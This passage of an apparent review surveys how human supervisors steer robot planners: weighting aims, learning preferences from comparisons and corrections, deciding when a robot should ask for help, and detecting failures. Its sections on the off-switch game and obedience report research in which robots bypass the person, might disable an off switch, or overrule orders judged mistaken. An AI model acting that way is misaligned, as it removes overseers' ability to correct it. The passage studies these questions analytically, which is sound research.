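One interpretation is that the supervisors made a mistake when they changed the weights. They had clear instructions, an optimizer that could follow those instructions, and enough time to compare plans, but their changes made the result worse. A designer who accepts this interpretation would lock the weights, or at least warn supervisors when a change lowers the score on the stated goals.

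On the second reading, the measures were incomplete. A commander who accepts a slightly slower route to keep aircraft away from enemy fire gets a lower score based on value and time, but has not planned badly. Participants said afterwards that they had set their own tolerance for risk and had considered more than the two stated goals. This supports the second reading, but people can invent good reasons for a choice after making it.

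Researchers could separate the two by asking each person to state their tolerance for risk before planning and then scoring the finished plan against it. If people with free control of the weights still did worse by their own standard, they would have made a mistake.

Results elsewhere are mixed. Thomer (2007) designed an interface for routing military aircraft that gave people more insight into how the algorithm reached its solution. The design significantly affected trust and, in some cases, the quality of the final plan. *Human-automated planner collaboration in complex resource allocation decision support systems* compares three ways of sharing a military planning task between a person and software, from mostly automatic to mostly human, and finds that none was clearly best across several measures.

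### Speaking to a language model

Hanson and colleagues observed that people who planned drone routes with an algorithm thought more about their goals than about numbers. A supervisor can state a goal in ordinary words, and a language model can turn it into numerical settings that a conventional optimizer uses to compute the plan.

*Hierarchical LLMs In-the-loop Optimization* (Wu, Tao and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system for drones that follow moving targets past zones where they may lose their sensors or radio links. One language model assigns targets to drones. Another sets four weights, one each for tracking error, control effort and the two kinds of danger zone. In trials with real drones, the weights changed every five seconds and the assignments every 20 to 30 seconds. The supervisor can add a remark at any time, and the software appends it to the description of the situation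 it sends to the models.

The software runs simple checks on the language models' output before passing it to the optimizer. It discards any assignment that gives a drone too many targets or leaves a target uncovered, and any weights outside preset bounds.

In a simulation with two drones and four targets, the accumulated tracking error was 120.1 with fixed settings, 116.9 with the language models, and 101.0 when a person also sent remarks. Most of the improvement came with the remarks, in which the person pointed out problems they had noticed. Sensor attacks on the drones fell from 31 to 23 to 19 across the same three conditions. The better tracking with remarks required the drones to fly about 5% further than without them. Wu and colleagues report a single figure for each condition and don't indicate how much it would vary between runs.

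They argue that such a system suits supervisors who lack the expertise to adjust a mathematical model. In this simulation, however, the supervisor told the models to focus on tracking because "the trace is not good". The trace is a statistic of the estimation error that a newcomer wouldn't know. An example from the trials with real drones fits the argument better. Both drones were assigned to both targets. The supervisor, without knowing the fix, remarked that the robots did not seem to be tracking, and the model then gave each drone one target.

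Language requires the least from the supervisor but leaves the most to interpretation. "The robots should be more aggressive", another of the remarks, could mean giving tracking more weight or giving danger less. Either setting could pass the checks, because they test whether the numbers are allowed, not whether they match what the supervisor meant. Newer models than the ones Wu and colleagues used may misread fewer remarks, but some remarks are ambiguous to people too. Showing the changed plan before the robots carry it out would let the supervisor catch a misreading, but it would also give the supervisor more to check.

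### Choosing among finished plans

Supervisors can choose from several plans instead of describing what they want. Shaikh and Goodrich present an interface for this in *Design and Evaluation of Adverb Palette*. The software first finds the Pareto-optimal plans, those that no other plan beats on every aim. The person then selects the trade-off they like.

This can reach plans that no setting of the weights would produce. Suppose the drone team has a compromise plan that scores 0.5 on searching and 0.55 on tracking. Neither of the original plans beats it on both aims. With searching weighted at 1, the compromise has a higher weighted total than the spread-out plan only if tracking's weight is above 1.2, and a higher total than the stay-close plan only if tracking's weight is below about 0.57. No weight satisfies both conditions, so an optimizer that adds up weighted scores will never propose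 the compromise, even if the supervisor would prefer it.

The supervisor does not have to specify anything in advance but has to look at the options, and the number of options grows quickly with the number of aims. Each choice also applies only to the current situation, so the supervisor has to choose again when the situation changes, unless the software can learn from the earlier choice.

### Learning the weights from comparisons

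Software can work backwards from a series of choices to the weights behind them. It shows the person two plans or two recorded movements, asks which is better, and repeats this with new pairs. Because people are not perfectly consistent, it treats each answer as evidence and not as proof. The usual choice model, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, is

P(person picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (score of A − score of B)))

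The larger the difference in score, the more likely the person is to pick the better plan. The number β measures how reliably they do so, and when β is zero, they are equally likely to pick either plan.

In the drone example, suppose the supervisor is either a searcher, who gives tracking a weight of 0.05, or an all-rounder, who gives it a weight of 1. The software initially assigns each type a probability of 50% and sets β to 10. By the formula, a searcher would pick the spread-out plan 99% of the time and an all-rounder 27% of the time. If the supervisor picks the spread-out plan, the probability that they are a searcher rises from 50% to 79%. If they pick the other plan, it falls to about 1%.

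Real systems do the same with a large sample of possible weight settings. They also have to choose their questions carefully, since one comparison yields at most one bit of information, as *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) points out. A common rule picks the question with the highest expected information gain:

gain = uncertainty about the weights now − expected uncertainty after the answer

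The question about the two drone plans has a gain of about 0.49 bits. If the searcher and the all-rounder would answer a question the same way, its gain is zero, however different the plans look. The best questions are ones on which the possible supervisors would all have clear opinions but disagree.

Picking questions this way reduces the number of answers needed, but it takes computing time, and each question has to wait for the previous answer. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) proposes choosing several questions at once, which may require more answers but less waiting. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) covers richer kinds of answer, such as ranking several options or moving a slider to show how strongly one prefers an option. The optimizer may not need exact weights, because different weights can lead to the same plan. *A Generalized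 Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) therefore picks questions to make the learned objective agree with the true one on a measure the designer chooses.

All this assumes that the objective function contains the right aims. If a delivery robot's objective function has no term for people in distress, comparisons can't be used to work out how much weight to give them.

### How many questions it takes

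Robots often start from a few demonstrations by a person, then ask questions to refine the weights. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) deals with the aims that people neglect while demonstrating. Someone who guides a robot arm carrying coffee may keep it well away from a laptop but give little attention to how close it comes to a person. An ordinary learning method then wrongly infers that the distance to the person hardly matters, and uses its early questions to correct that error.

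The method sorts the aims into three groups before choosing any questions. It keeps what it learned from the demonstrations about the aims they covered well, discards what it learned about the aims they neglected, and assumes that irrelevant aims, such as the distance to an apple on the table, have weights near zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty concerns the neglected aims, so the information-gain rule picks questions about them without further instruction.

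In simulations of two household tasks, this method beat the ordinary one by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, measured by how well the learned weights picked out good movements. Sorting errors reduce the benefit because the method then throws away something the person taught correctly.

Merker and colleagues also tested the method with 12 people, who each answered 80 comparisons, ten for each of two tasks under each of four conditions. Learning improved significantly when the robot used the corrected starting point. It also improved when the robot told people which aim to focus on, and it improved most when the robot did both. Being told which aim to focus on also made the questions feel easier.

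However, an answer about only one aim does not indicate how to balance it against the others. In the simulations with a single neglected aim, the explanations helped at first, but results declined as the answers accumulated. One participant was unsure how much to prioritize the named aim over the other factors.

A working supervisor may need to answer more than ten questions. The participants had a short list of aims and had seen three movements that illustrated the right balance between them, so they were passing on an objective the researchers had chosen. The researchers also gave the method the correct sorting of aims. A supervisor who has not yet decided how much delay a safer route is worth may answer less consistently.

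### Learning from corrections

A correction shows the optimizer a better plan directly. The person pushes the arm onto another path or redraws a route, and the software shifts the weights towards whatever the corrected plan does better. A simple rule is

new w = old w + α × (a of the corrected plan − a of the original plan)

for each aim, where α sets the size of the step. Suppose the drone supervisor replaces the spread-out plan with the stay-close one, starting from weights of 1 for searching and 0.05 for tracking. With α at 0.5, the weights become 0.75 and 0.35, and the optimizer would still propose spreading out. A second identical correction moves them to 0.5 and 0.65, and the optimizer then proposes staying close by itself.

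The rule also lowered the weight of searching, although the supervisor may have wanted only better tracking. A correction usually changes several aims at once, and the software can't determine which change the person intended. Some of the methods that Merker and colleagues review check how well any setting of the weights would explain a correction, and flag corrections that no setting explains well. A separate technique can use takeovers to train a robot's behaviour directly, without an objective function.

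Physical corrections are tiring. Merker and colleagues compared their participants with 12 people in an earlier study who had given corrective demonstrations by moving the arm by hand. On a standard workload questionnaire, physical demand averaged 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for demonstrations. Overall workload was 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for demonstrations, but the difference was not statistically significant, and most of it disappeared when physical demand was excluded. The study found no clear sign that comparisons were less mentally demanding.

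## When asking the supervisor is worth its cost

Comparisons and corrections teach an optimizer how much its aims matter in general. To decide in the middle of a job whether a particular action is worth a question, a robot also needs a rule for weighing the supervisor's time against what the answer is likely to save.

### One action, one question

Suppose the delivery robot at the blocked path has found a way round by the street and estimates, with probability p, that taking it is right. Methods for estimating p are a separate subject. If the action is right, it gains G. If it is wrong, it loses L. Staying put gains nothing, and a request costs c in the same units. With a supervisor who is always right, the expected values are

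go: p × G − (1 − p) × L

stay: 0

ask: p × G − c

The robot that asks never loses L, because the supervisor refuses every bad plan. Asking beats staying when p × G is greater than c, and it beats going when (1 − p) × L is greater than c. The robot should therefore ask when

the smaller of p × G and (1 − p) × L > c

With G = 10, L = 100 and c = 2, the robot asks when p is between 0.20 and 0.98. Below that range the plan is too unlikely to be good, and above it a loss is too unlikely to justify the interruption.

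A robot that could not ask would go whenever p exceeded 100/110, or about 0.91. An answer is worth most at exactly that point, where it gains 7.1 units after subtracting the penalty for asking. Because a mistake loses ten times what a success gains, the robot needs the supervisor most when it is already 91% sure of its plan.

### A supervisor who makes mistakes

Real supervisors refuse some good plans and approve some bad ones. If r is the share of good plans they refuse and b the share of bad plans they approve, then

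ask: p × (1 − r) × G − (1 − p) × b × L − c

With both shares at 5%, the range of p in which asking is worthwhile shrinks to about 0.48 to 0.97. The lower end moves much further than the upper end, almost entirely because of wrong approvals. At p = 0.3, for example, 70% of the plans sent to the supervisor are bad. The few that the supervisor approves by mistake lose an average of 3.5 units per request, which is more than either the value of the supervisor's time or the gain from approved good plans.

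| Good plans refused | Bad plans approved | Cost of a request | Robot should ask when p is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 2 | 0.20 and 0.98 |
| 5% | 5% | 2 | 0.48 and 0.97 |
| 5% | 5% | 5 | 0.69 and 0.94 |
| 5% | 30% | 2 | 0.81 and 0.96 |

Asking more often is therefore not automatically safer. If a robot's plan is probably bad, the robot should usually drop it, because a fallible supervisor might approve it. If both error rates in this example reached 39%, asking would never be worthwhile.

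Designers also need the supervisor's error rate on the plans the robot sends for approval. A supervisor who approves 5% of bad plans overall may approve far more of the bad plans that look good through the robot's cameras, as with the glass bus shelter in Chicago. As the last row of the table shows, asking the supervisor is then useful in only a narrow range of cases.

The cost c changes during the day. It rises when other robots are waiting for the same person, and the range in which asking is worthwhile then narrows from both ends. A fixed threshold such as "ask below 95%" will therefore be wrong for part of every shift.

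Errors in p matter most when p is close to 1. Suppose the robot sets p at 0.99 for plans that are right only 80% of the time. If it goes ahead, it loses 12 units on average, whereas asking a supervisor who errs 5% of the time would have gained 4.6. If it instead asks about a plan that is certain to be right, it does only 2.5 units worse on average than if it had gone ahead. An engineer who doubts the robot's high estimates will therefore lose less by letting it ask too often than by letting it ask too rarely.

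### Deferring when the answer is free

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied the same choice with c set to zero. A robot that is switched off can't finish its task, so they asked when it would have a reason to let a person switch it off. In their game the robot can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. The person then either lets the action proceed or switches the robot off.

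The robot aims to maximize the person's utility but is uncertain how much the action would bring. A rational person allows the action only if its utility is positive, so the robot learns from permission that the action is good and from a press of the switch that it would have done harm. Either way, the robot does at least as well by waiting as by deciding alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot strictly prefers to wait whenever it gives some probability to both possibilities. With just two possible outcomes, its incentive to wait is the smaller of p × G and (1 − p) × L, which is the rule above without the cost.

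The proof assumes that the person's choice depends on whether the action is good. If the person pressed the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's estimate of what it should do is fairly accurate, and the child is a poor judge of its driving, so an off switch within the child's reach would make the trip less safe.

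For people between these extremes, they model the robot's belief about the action's value as a bell curve with average μ and variance σ². The incentive to wait is then

σ² × s − |μ| × k

where s measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action as it gets better, and k is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. A more uncertain robot has more reason to wait, and so does a robot with a more discerning supervisor. In the delivery example, if requests cost nothing and the supervisor makes 5% errors in both directions, the robot should still go ahead alone once p exceeds about 0.995.

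In the formula, the robot's incentive to defer to a fallible person disappears as σ² approaches zero, even if the robot is certain of something false. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident robot will be difficult to correct.

Designers can't fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because an underconfident robot waits when it should act. In simulations, the resulting loss grew faster when the robot had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance between the robot's uncertainty and the person's irrationality. The game also treats the person's decision as the robot's only source of information. With another source, a robot might disable the off switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

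### When obedience costs value

A supervisor may also give an order the robot did not ask for. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that treats orders as evidence about what the person wants. The second robot infers the person's weights from all the orders so far, much as in learning from comparisons. It then takes the action that scores best by those weights, even if that goes against the latest order.

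The ideal robot always obeys a person who always gives the best order. If the person sometimes errs, the robot does better on average by occasionally disobeying, because many past orders together reveal the person's aims more reliably than one order does. In simulations by Milli and colleagues with ten actions and ten features (measurable aspects of an action), the advantage of occasionally disobeying was eventually larger with a more erratic person, but it took longer to appear because erratic orders are weaker evidence.

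This argument for disobedience requires the robot to consider the right features. When Milli and colleagues removed some that the person cared about, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. For example, a robot that measures only delay and collision risk would treat an order to back away from a stretcher as a mistake. Adding irrelevant features did far less harm, because the robot was more obedient than it needed to be but still ended up with the full advantage.

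Such a robot would overrule some orders no matter how often the supervisor repeated them. In the drone example, no positive weights make the compromise plan score best, so a robot that considers only positive weights would always overrule an order to choose that plan.

Milli and colleagues propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order for a trial period, ten orders in their simulation. For each order, it also calculates what it would have done if that order were its only evidence. With one common way of estimating the weights, a robot that has the right features should agree with nearly every order. If it often disagrees, its list of features is probably incomplete, and it should keep obeying. In the simulation, a robot using this test did better than one without it when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

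They suggest that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should lean towards obedience for now. The case for leaning that way seems stronger for a street robot, because its list of features can never be complete.

### When the robot knows something the person does not

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows, but a remote supervisor usually doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024) shows that a person who lacks some of that information should not always make the final decision, even if they are perfectly rational.

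In their example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the person knows which. The deletion code was written for either 1.0 (legacy) or 2.0 (modern), and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0.

| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
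|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person learns nothing about the code from its request. The person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where approving has an average payoff of −1, and approve on version 2.0, where the average is 2. This policy's average payoff over all cases is 1.

The pair can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The average rises to 7/4 because legacy code never does much damage and the person now knows that any request concerns modern code. The assistant bypasses the person half the time, even though both want the same outcome and neither makes mistakes.

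If the assistant always asked and could tell the person which code it had, the person would approve exactly the two good combinations, and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that a robot that can pass on everything it has observed can defer every time without loss. A good request therefore includes information the robot has that the supervisor can't see, such as a weak sensor reading.

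Partial improvements in information or communication have less predictable effects. In some of their games, an optimal robot defers less often when the person has more information or the robot can send slightly richer messages. More information never lowers the payoff when both sides play optimally, but it can if the person ignores what they could infer from the robot's decision to ask, as a busy supervisor may well do.

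These results also assume that asking the supervisor has no drawbacks. According to Garber and colleagues, Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the original game's main results depend on this assumption. When asking does have a drawback, as it does for a delivery robot, the robot should sometimes act alone even if its supervisor is perfect.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

So far, a mistake has had a known loss L. But some mistakes are irreparable, and a learning robot may not know in advance which actions cause them. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) examines what a robot can guarantee in that case.

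Most learning algorithms try many actions and keep the ones that work. Their guarantees concern average performance, which is not enough when a single mistake can be irreversible. A robot with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per decision has only about a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over a thousand decisions. Plaut and colleagues therefore multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at every step and compare the product with that of a mentor who would have made every decision.

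The robot never observes these chances. At each step it either acts or asks the mentor, who immediately shows it the right action, or at least the action the mentor would take. Without a mentor, the robot could learn about an untried action only by trying it, and the first try might cause the catastrophe. Calculation can't remove this risk, because nothing the robot has seen distinguishes a harmless new action from a fatal one.

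Besides access to a mentor, Plaut and colleagues need the assumption that advice carries over between similar situations. If the mentor approved an action in one situation, taking it in a nearby one adds a risk of at most a constant times the distance between the two.

Even then, they prove that in the worst case a robot that asks about an ever smaller share of its decisions is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They divide the possible situations into many small sections and make the safe action in each section independent of the others. If there are more sections than requests, the robot has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds a small risk, but the risks accumulate until a catastrophe is nearly certain, even though the mentor would have been safe throughout.

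To avoid this result, they add a third assumption, that the mentor follows a rule from a known set that is simple enough to learn.

1. It gives each candidate rule a weight, and lowers the weight when the rule disagrees with the mentor's answers.
2. At each step it picks a rule, favouring those with high weights, and looks up the action that rule proposes.
3. It finds the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor chose that action. If even that one is too different, it asks. Otherwise it acts.
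4. It also asks at random now and then, so that the weights keep improving.

The weights keep wrong actions rare, and the similarity check keeps each of them from being very dangerous. As the number of decisions T grows, the robot's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of decisions on which it asks approaches zero. The number of requests grows no faster than roughly

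T^((4n + 1) / (4n + 2))

where n is the number of measurements that describe a situation. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, a million decisions with n = 1 give about 100,000 requests. With n = 10 the figure is about 720,000, and the share would not fall to one in ten until the robot had made 10⁴² decisions. These are upper limits, so the algorithm may ask much less in practice. But a robot that describes its surroundings with dozens of sensor readings gets almost no useful promise about the supervisor's workload.

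The safety guarantee also depends on how safe the mentor is. If the mentor regularly approves dangerous actions, the robot learns to be dangerous too. Plaut and colleagues think it may be better to avoid applications that have no reliably safe mentor.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) keeps the same basic idea. The robot follows an ordinary learning algorithm in familiar states and asks for help in unfamiliar ones. A state again counts as familiar if it is close to relevant earlier requests. According to the paper, its objective can also be read as limiting total irreversible damage, which need not come from a single disaster. That reading fits most robots better, since scratches and broken goods accumulate.

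### Paying for a human operator

A robot can risk failure when someone can repair the damage. In *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2023) tested a robot that chooses between its own controllers and a human operator before each attempt at a task. They counted a demonstration by the operator as 1 unit of human effort and a failure as 5, which represents the time a person needs to recover the robot. The operator's demonstrations also train one of the robot's controllers.

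The method assumes that the operator always succeeds. On a single attempt, the robot should then use its own controller if its chance of success is above 80%. Over many attempts it should take more risks, because trying also shows how good the controller is. The software estimates the chance of success p from attempts that began in similar situations, along with the uncertainty s of that estimate, and rates its own controller at

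5 × (1 − p − α × s)

where α sets how adventurous the robot is. With p at 0.6, s at 0.25 and α at 1, the result is 0.75. This is less than the price of a demonstration, so the robot tries the task itself, although the plain estimate of its cost is 2.

Uncertainty therefore makes this robot more likely to act alone, while in the off-switch game and in Plaut and colleagues' algorithm it makes the robot more likely to turn to the person. Exploring makes sense here because the worst outcome counts as much as five demonstrations. The same formula would be reckless on a robot whose first failure could injure someone.

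Rigter and colleagues tested their method in a simulated task in which a robot arm pushed blocks across a table 1,200 times. They compared it with a fixed schedule in which the operator gave all the demonstrations first and the robot then worked alone. The best fixed schedule they tried had an average total cost of 934, while their method, which chose attempt by attempt, had one between 758 and 820, depending on α. Raising the cost of a failure from 3 to 5 to 7 increased the average number of demonstrations from 281 to 332 to 421, as expected from the rule for a single decision.

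On an easier simulated task, driving through a gap, the best fixed schedule had a cost of 349 and the best version of the new method had a cost of 358. A short series of demonstrations was enough to learn the task, so choosing when to ask helped little.

They also ran the comparison on a real wheeled robot that tried to get through a partly closed door 400 times. Both methods used 142 demonstrations. The total cost was 442 for the new method and 517 for the fixed schedule, which works out to 60 failures against 75. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance could explain part of the gap.

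An operator who drove the robot through the door every time, and always succeeded, would have cost only 400. Both methods had cost more than that by the end of the experiment. The trained controller could save work later, but whether the training was worthwhile depends on how long the robot keeps using that door.

### Requests that change the supervisor

Asking for help can affect how the supervisor treats the robot afterwards. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) studied this with a simulated robot that collects objects from shelves. For each object, the robot either tries by itself or asks the supervisor to operate the arm. The supervisor can interrupt an autonomous attempt and take over.

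The team earns 3 points if the robot succeeds alone, 1 if it asks, and none for an interruption. It loses 4 points if the robot fails. The robot succeeds in 97% of easy cases and 75% of hard ones, where obstacles are in the way.

In the first experiment, the robot asked the supervisor at random. The researchers used data from 33 people, with 71 trials each, to fit a model in which the supervisor's trust is either high or low and the robot must infer which from the supervisor's behaviour. With this model, they estimated that in hard cases people let the robot continue 94% of the time when trust is high and 43% when it is low.

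Under the best policy computed from this model, the robot never asks the supervisor in easy cases. In hard cases it asks unless the probability that trust is high exceeds about 0.73.

That threshold follows almost exactly from the points at stake in the current trial. An uninterrupted attempt at a hard case is worth 3 × 0.75 − 4 × 0.25 = 1.25 points on average. When trust is high, the supervisor usually allows the attempt, so trying is worth about 1.18 points, compared with 1 for asking. When trust is low, trying is worth 0.54. The two options break even when the probability of high trust is 0.73. The robot seems to gain mainly by predicting when the supervisor would interrupt, and little of its policy appears to depend on building trust for later.

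The evidence that asking builds trust is also weak. In the model, the estimated chance that a request in a hard case turns low trust into high trust is 0.13, with an uncertainty of 0.17, so the true effect could be zero. The estimate for a success in a hard case is much larger, at 0.64, with an uncertainty of 0.27.

A second experiment tested the trust-based policy on 18 other people, who each did 40 trials with it and 40 with a robot that never asked. The median score was 84 with the policy and 69 without it, a statistically significant difference. People also reported more trust after working with the robot that asked, with an average of 50.7 versus 44.9 on the researchers' scale.

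The comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from tracking trust, because the other robot never asked. A robot that asked in every hard case would have earned a guaranteed 20 points in those cases and, based on its success rate, about 56 in the easy ones. Its total of about 76 would be roughly halfway between the two medians. Testing that simpler robot would show whether modeling trust improves the score enough to justify the extra work.

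The participants were also watching one robot the whole time, so a request did not pull them away from anything else. A person supervising a fleet would often be watching another robot, so a request would be more disruptive, but the person would also be less likely to make an unwanted interruption to the robot's work.

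## How a robot detects that it needs help

Whether a request for help is worthwhile depends on p, the probability that the robot's plan is right. The robot can't observe p directly, so it needs warning signs it can detect while it works. Engineers use five main kinds, and each misses certain errors.

### Warning signs

The simplest way for a robot to detect that it needs help is to check for a broken rule or a timeout. A delivery robot might call its supervisor after two minutes on the same spot, or when its wheels turn without moving it. These checks are easy to implement, but they cover only what an engineer thought to measure, and a timeout triggers a call only after the robot has lost the full waiting period.

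A low probability on the chosen action is a more general sign that the robot needs help, since many planners and neural networks attach a probability to each action they consider. A robot relying on this sign won't ask for help when it gives a high probability to a wrong action. It may also ask for help needlessly, because a robot with several good ways to grasp a cup may give each a low probability.

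An engineer can also train several models for the same job, or draw several actions from one model, and have the robot ask for help when the actions differ. But models trained on the same data often make the same mistakes, so the robot may not ask for help when it should.

Software can detect unfamiliar input by measuring how far the current camera image, or a network's internal representation of it, is from earlier data. This can catch situations nobody foresaw, but it can also flag harmless changes, such as a new tablecloth, and miss failures in familiar settings, such as when a robot drops a cup in a familiar kitchen. It may also miss a pane of glass that the sensors register as open space, because the input may not look unusual.

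Finally, a predictor can learn from past runs which patterns go with failure. Someone has to collect examples of failure first, and the predictor may miss kinds that were not among them.

*SAFE* (2025) compares the last four signs on vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. The table gives the chance that a failed run receives a higher warning score than a successful one, so 50% is no better than guessing. All the figures are for simulated tasks the detectors had not seen, and each row shows the version with the best average.

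| Warning sign | With the π₀-FAST model | Average over all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Low probability | 69% | 62% |
| Disagreement among ten sampled actions | 74% | 71% |
| Unfamiliar internal features | 85% | 74% |
| Trained predictor | 80% | 78% |

The averages are not fully comparable, since the researchers could test low probability on only two of the four combinations of model and simulator. The measure of unfamiliarity also had an advantage because it compared each run with past failures as well as successes. Most of the trained predictor's lead over this measure comes from one simulator, in which the researchers held out a single task per robot at a time. On a real arm with 13 tasks, the best trained predictor again came first, but a simple distance measure was close behind.

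### Conformal prediction

All these signs except fixed rules produce a number, and someone has to choose the value that triggers a request for help. Conformal prediction sets that threshold from past cases with known answers. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied it to robots that plan with a language model. The paper's system, KnowNo, works as follows.

1. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
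2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. Before the robot starts work, people mark the right option in a set of calibration cases. Each case gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option, so a high score means the model did badly.
4. The designer chooses an error limit ε. With N calibration cases, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k = (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up.
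5. In a new situation, the software scores every option as 1 minus its probability and keeps those at or below the threshold.
6. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the supervisor to choose.

With 99 calibration cases and an error limit of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.8. Someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. The model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.70 and the metal bowl 0.25, and the other three options share the remaining 0.05. The bowls score 0.30 and 0.75, so both stay, while the other options score at least 0.95 and drop out. Because more than one option remains, the robot asks for help.

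If the new situation comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its right option's score is equally likely to land at any of 100 places in the ranking. In 90 of those places, the score doesn't exceed the threshold, so the robot keeps the right option at least 90% of the time.

This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, but the robot then asks for help more often. In Ren and colleagues' kitchen tasks, a robot using KnowNo asked for help in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM 2 and in 86% with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which tended to be biased towards the last two options on the list regardless of their content. Both models are now out of date, but the method works the same way with newer ones.

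### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% is an average over situations like those in the calibration set. The robot could be right 99% of the time when instructions are clear and far less often when they are vague. If it moves to a different kitchen, the guarantee no longer applies.

The average also includes the cases in which the robot asks. Suppose the overall error rate is 10%, the robot asks in 60% of cases, and all its errors fall in the other 40%. Then a quarter of the actions it takes alone are wrong. The guarantee therefore doesn't tell a supervisor that the robot is 90% likely to be right when it doesn't ask.

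The threshold also depends on which cases happen to be in the calibration set. With 99 cases, the true rate for a particular threshold can easily be three percentage points above or below 90%. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a stricter threshold, so that the true rate would meet the target for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn.

The right option must also be on the list, and the supervisor must choose correctly. If the right option is missing, the "not listed" option helps only if the model gives it enough probability to pass the threshold.

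KnowNo also assumes that the robot can carry out the plan it settles on. In the kitchen tests, the designers set a target of 85%. The robot ended up with a correct plan in 87% of cases but completed the task in only 76%, so the guarantee held only for the plans.

A job with several steps needs a stricter test, since one wrong step can ruin it. KnowNo therefore scores each calibration sequence by its worst step. In 50 trials with a real robot arm that sorted toy food, it completed 74% of the jobs, close to its 75% target, compared with 38% without help. It asked for help at 58% of steps. A simpler rule, which adds up the most likely options until they reach a set total probability, had about the same success but asked at 72% of steps. KnowNo thus made about a fifth fewer requests, though it still asked at least once in 92% of jobs.

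*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops the assumption that the robot can execute every plan. The robot draws several possible movements from its controller, predicts what each would lead to, and describes the results in words. A vision-language model judges which descriptions match the instruction, with "none of the above" as an additional option. A threshold set by conformal prediction determines which options remain. If one movement remains, the robot performs it. If several remain, the robot asks the person a question, such as which side they meant. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot asks the person to take over, and the controller later learns from the correction.

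This separates problems a person can resolve by answering a question in a few words from those that require guiding the arm, which takes time and skill. Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement in ambiguous situations over earlier methods that also had a model choose among sampled movements but did not calibrate its judgement. The method still depends on the accuracy of the predicted outcomes. If the prediction shows a block sliding into a hole that it would actually miss, the vision-language model wrongly judges the movement successful.

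### Learning when to ask

A robot can also learn by trial and error when to ask for help, without an explicit measure of uncertainty. In *Learning When to Ask for Help*, Igbinedion and Karaman (2023) added a small second network to an existing program that steers a simulated robot through buildings by camera. At every step, this network uses the program's internal representation of the image and the direction of the goal to determine whether the robot carries on or hands control to an expert. The expert was a route planner with access to the shortest path. Training rewarded the network for reaching the goal and penalized it for using the expert.

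| Penalty for asking | Goals reached | Steps taken by the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | 52.3% | 0% |
| Full | 62.2% | 12.6% |
| Half | 90.6% | 30.0% |
| None | 95.9% | 71.4% |

With half the penalty, the expert often stepped in at dead ends and tight obstacles, where the robot alone got stuck. But the study doesn't compare this robot with one that hands over 30% of its steps at random. The expert knew the best route, so even badly timed help would have been useful, and the table can't show how much of the gain came from good timing.

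Igbinedion and Karaman then tested the system, without retraining, in a simulated university building with a real person as the expert. The robot reached 1 of 14 goals alone and 13 when the person controlled it for 23% of the steps. The improvement is too large to be luck, but it comes from one person who already knew the building. That person also had to keep paying attention during the other 77% of the steps, to be ready to take the joystick when asked.

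### Detectors for vision-language-action models

KnowNo chooses among a few written options, but a vision-language-action model produces a long stream of small movements. Its mistakes often develop gradually, for instance as a gripper drifts away from its target, so recent detectors track a signal over time.

The π₀-FAST model outputs a robot's movements as tokens. In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) trained a small network to detect when the robot needs help from patterns in the uncertainty of each token. They tested it on 160 runs of a real arm in a toy kitchen, with tasks such as lifting a carrot. One version learned from an expert's labels of whether each step needed help, and another learned only from whether each run succeeded. They also tried a conformal threshold on the uncertainty of the whole step.

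| Detector | Steps needing help that it caught | Requests that were justified |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on step labels | 78.4% | 80.0% |
| Trained on outcomes of runs | 18.5% | 85.3% |
| Conformal threshold | 81.8% | 32.3% |

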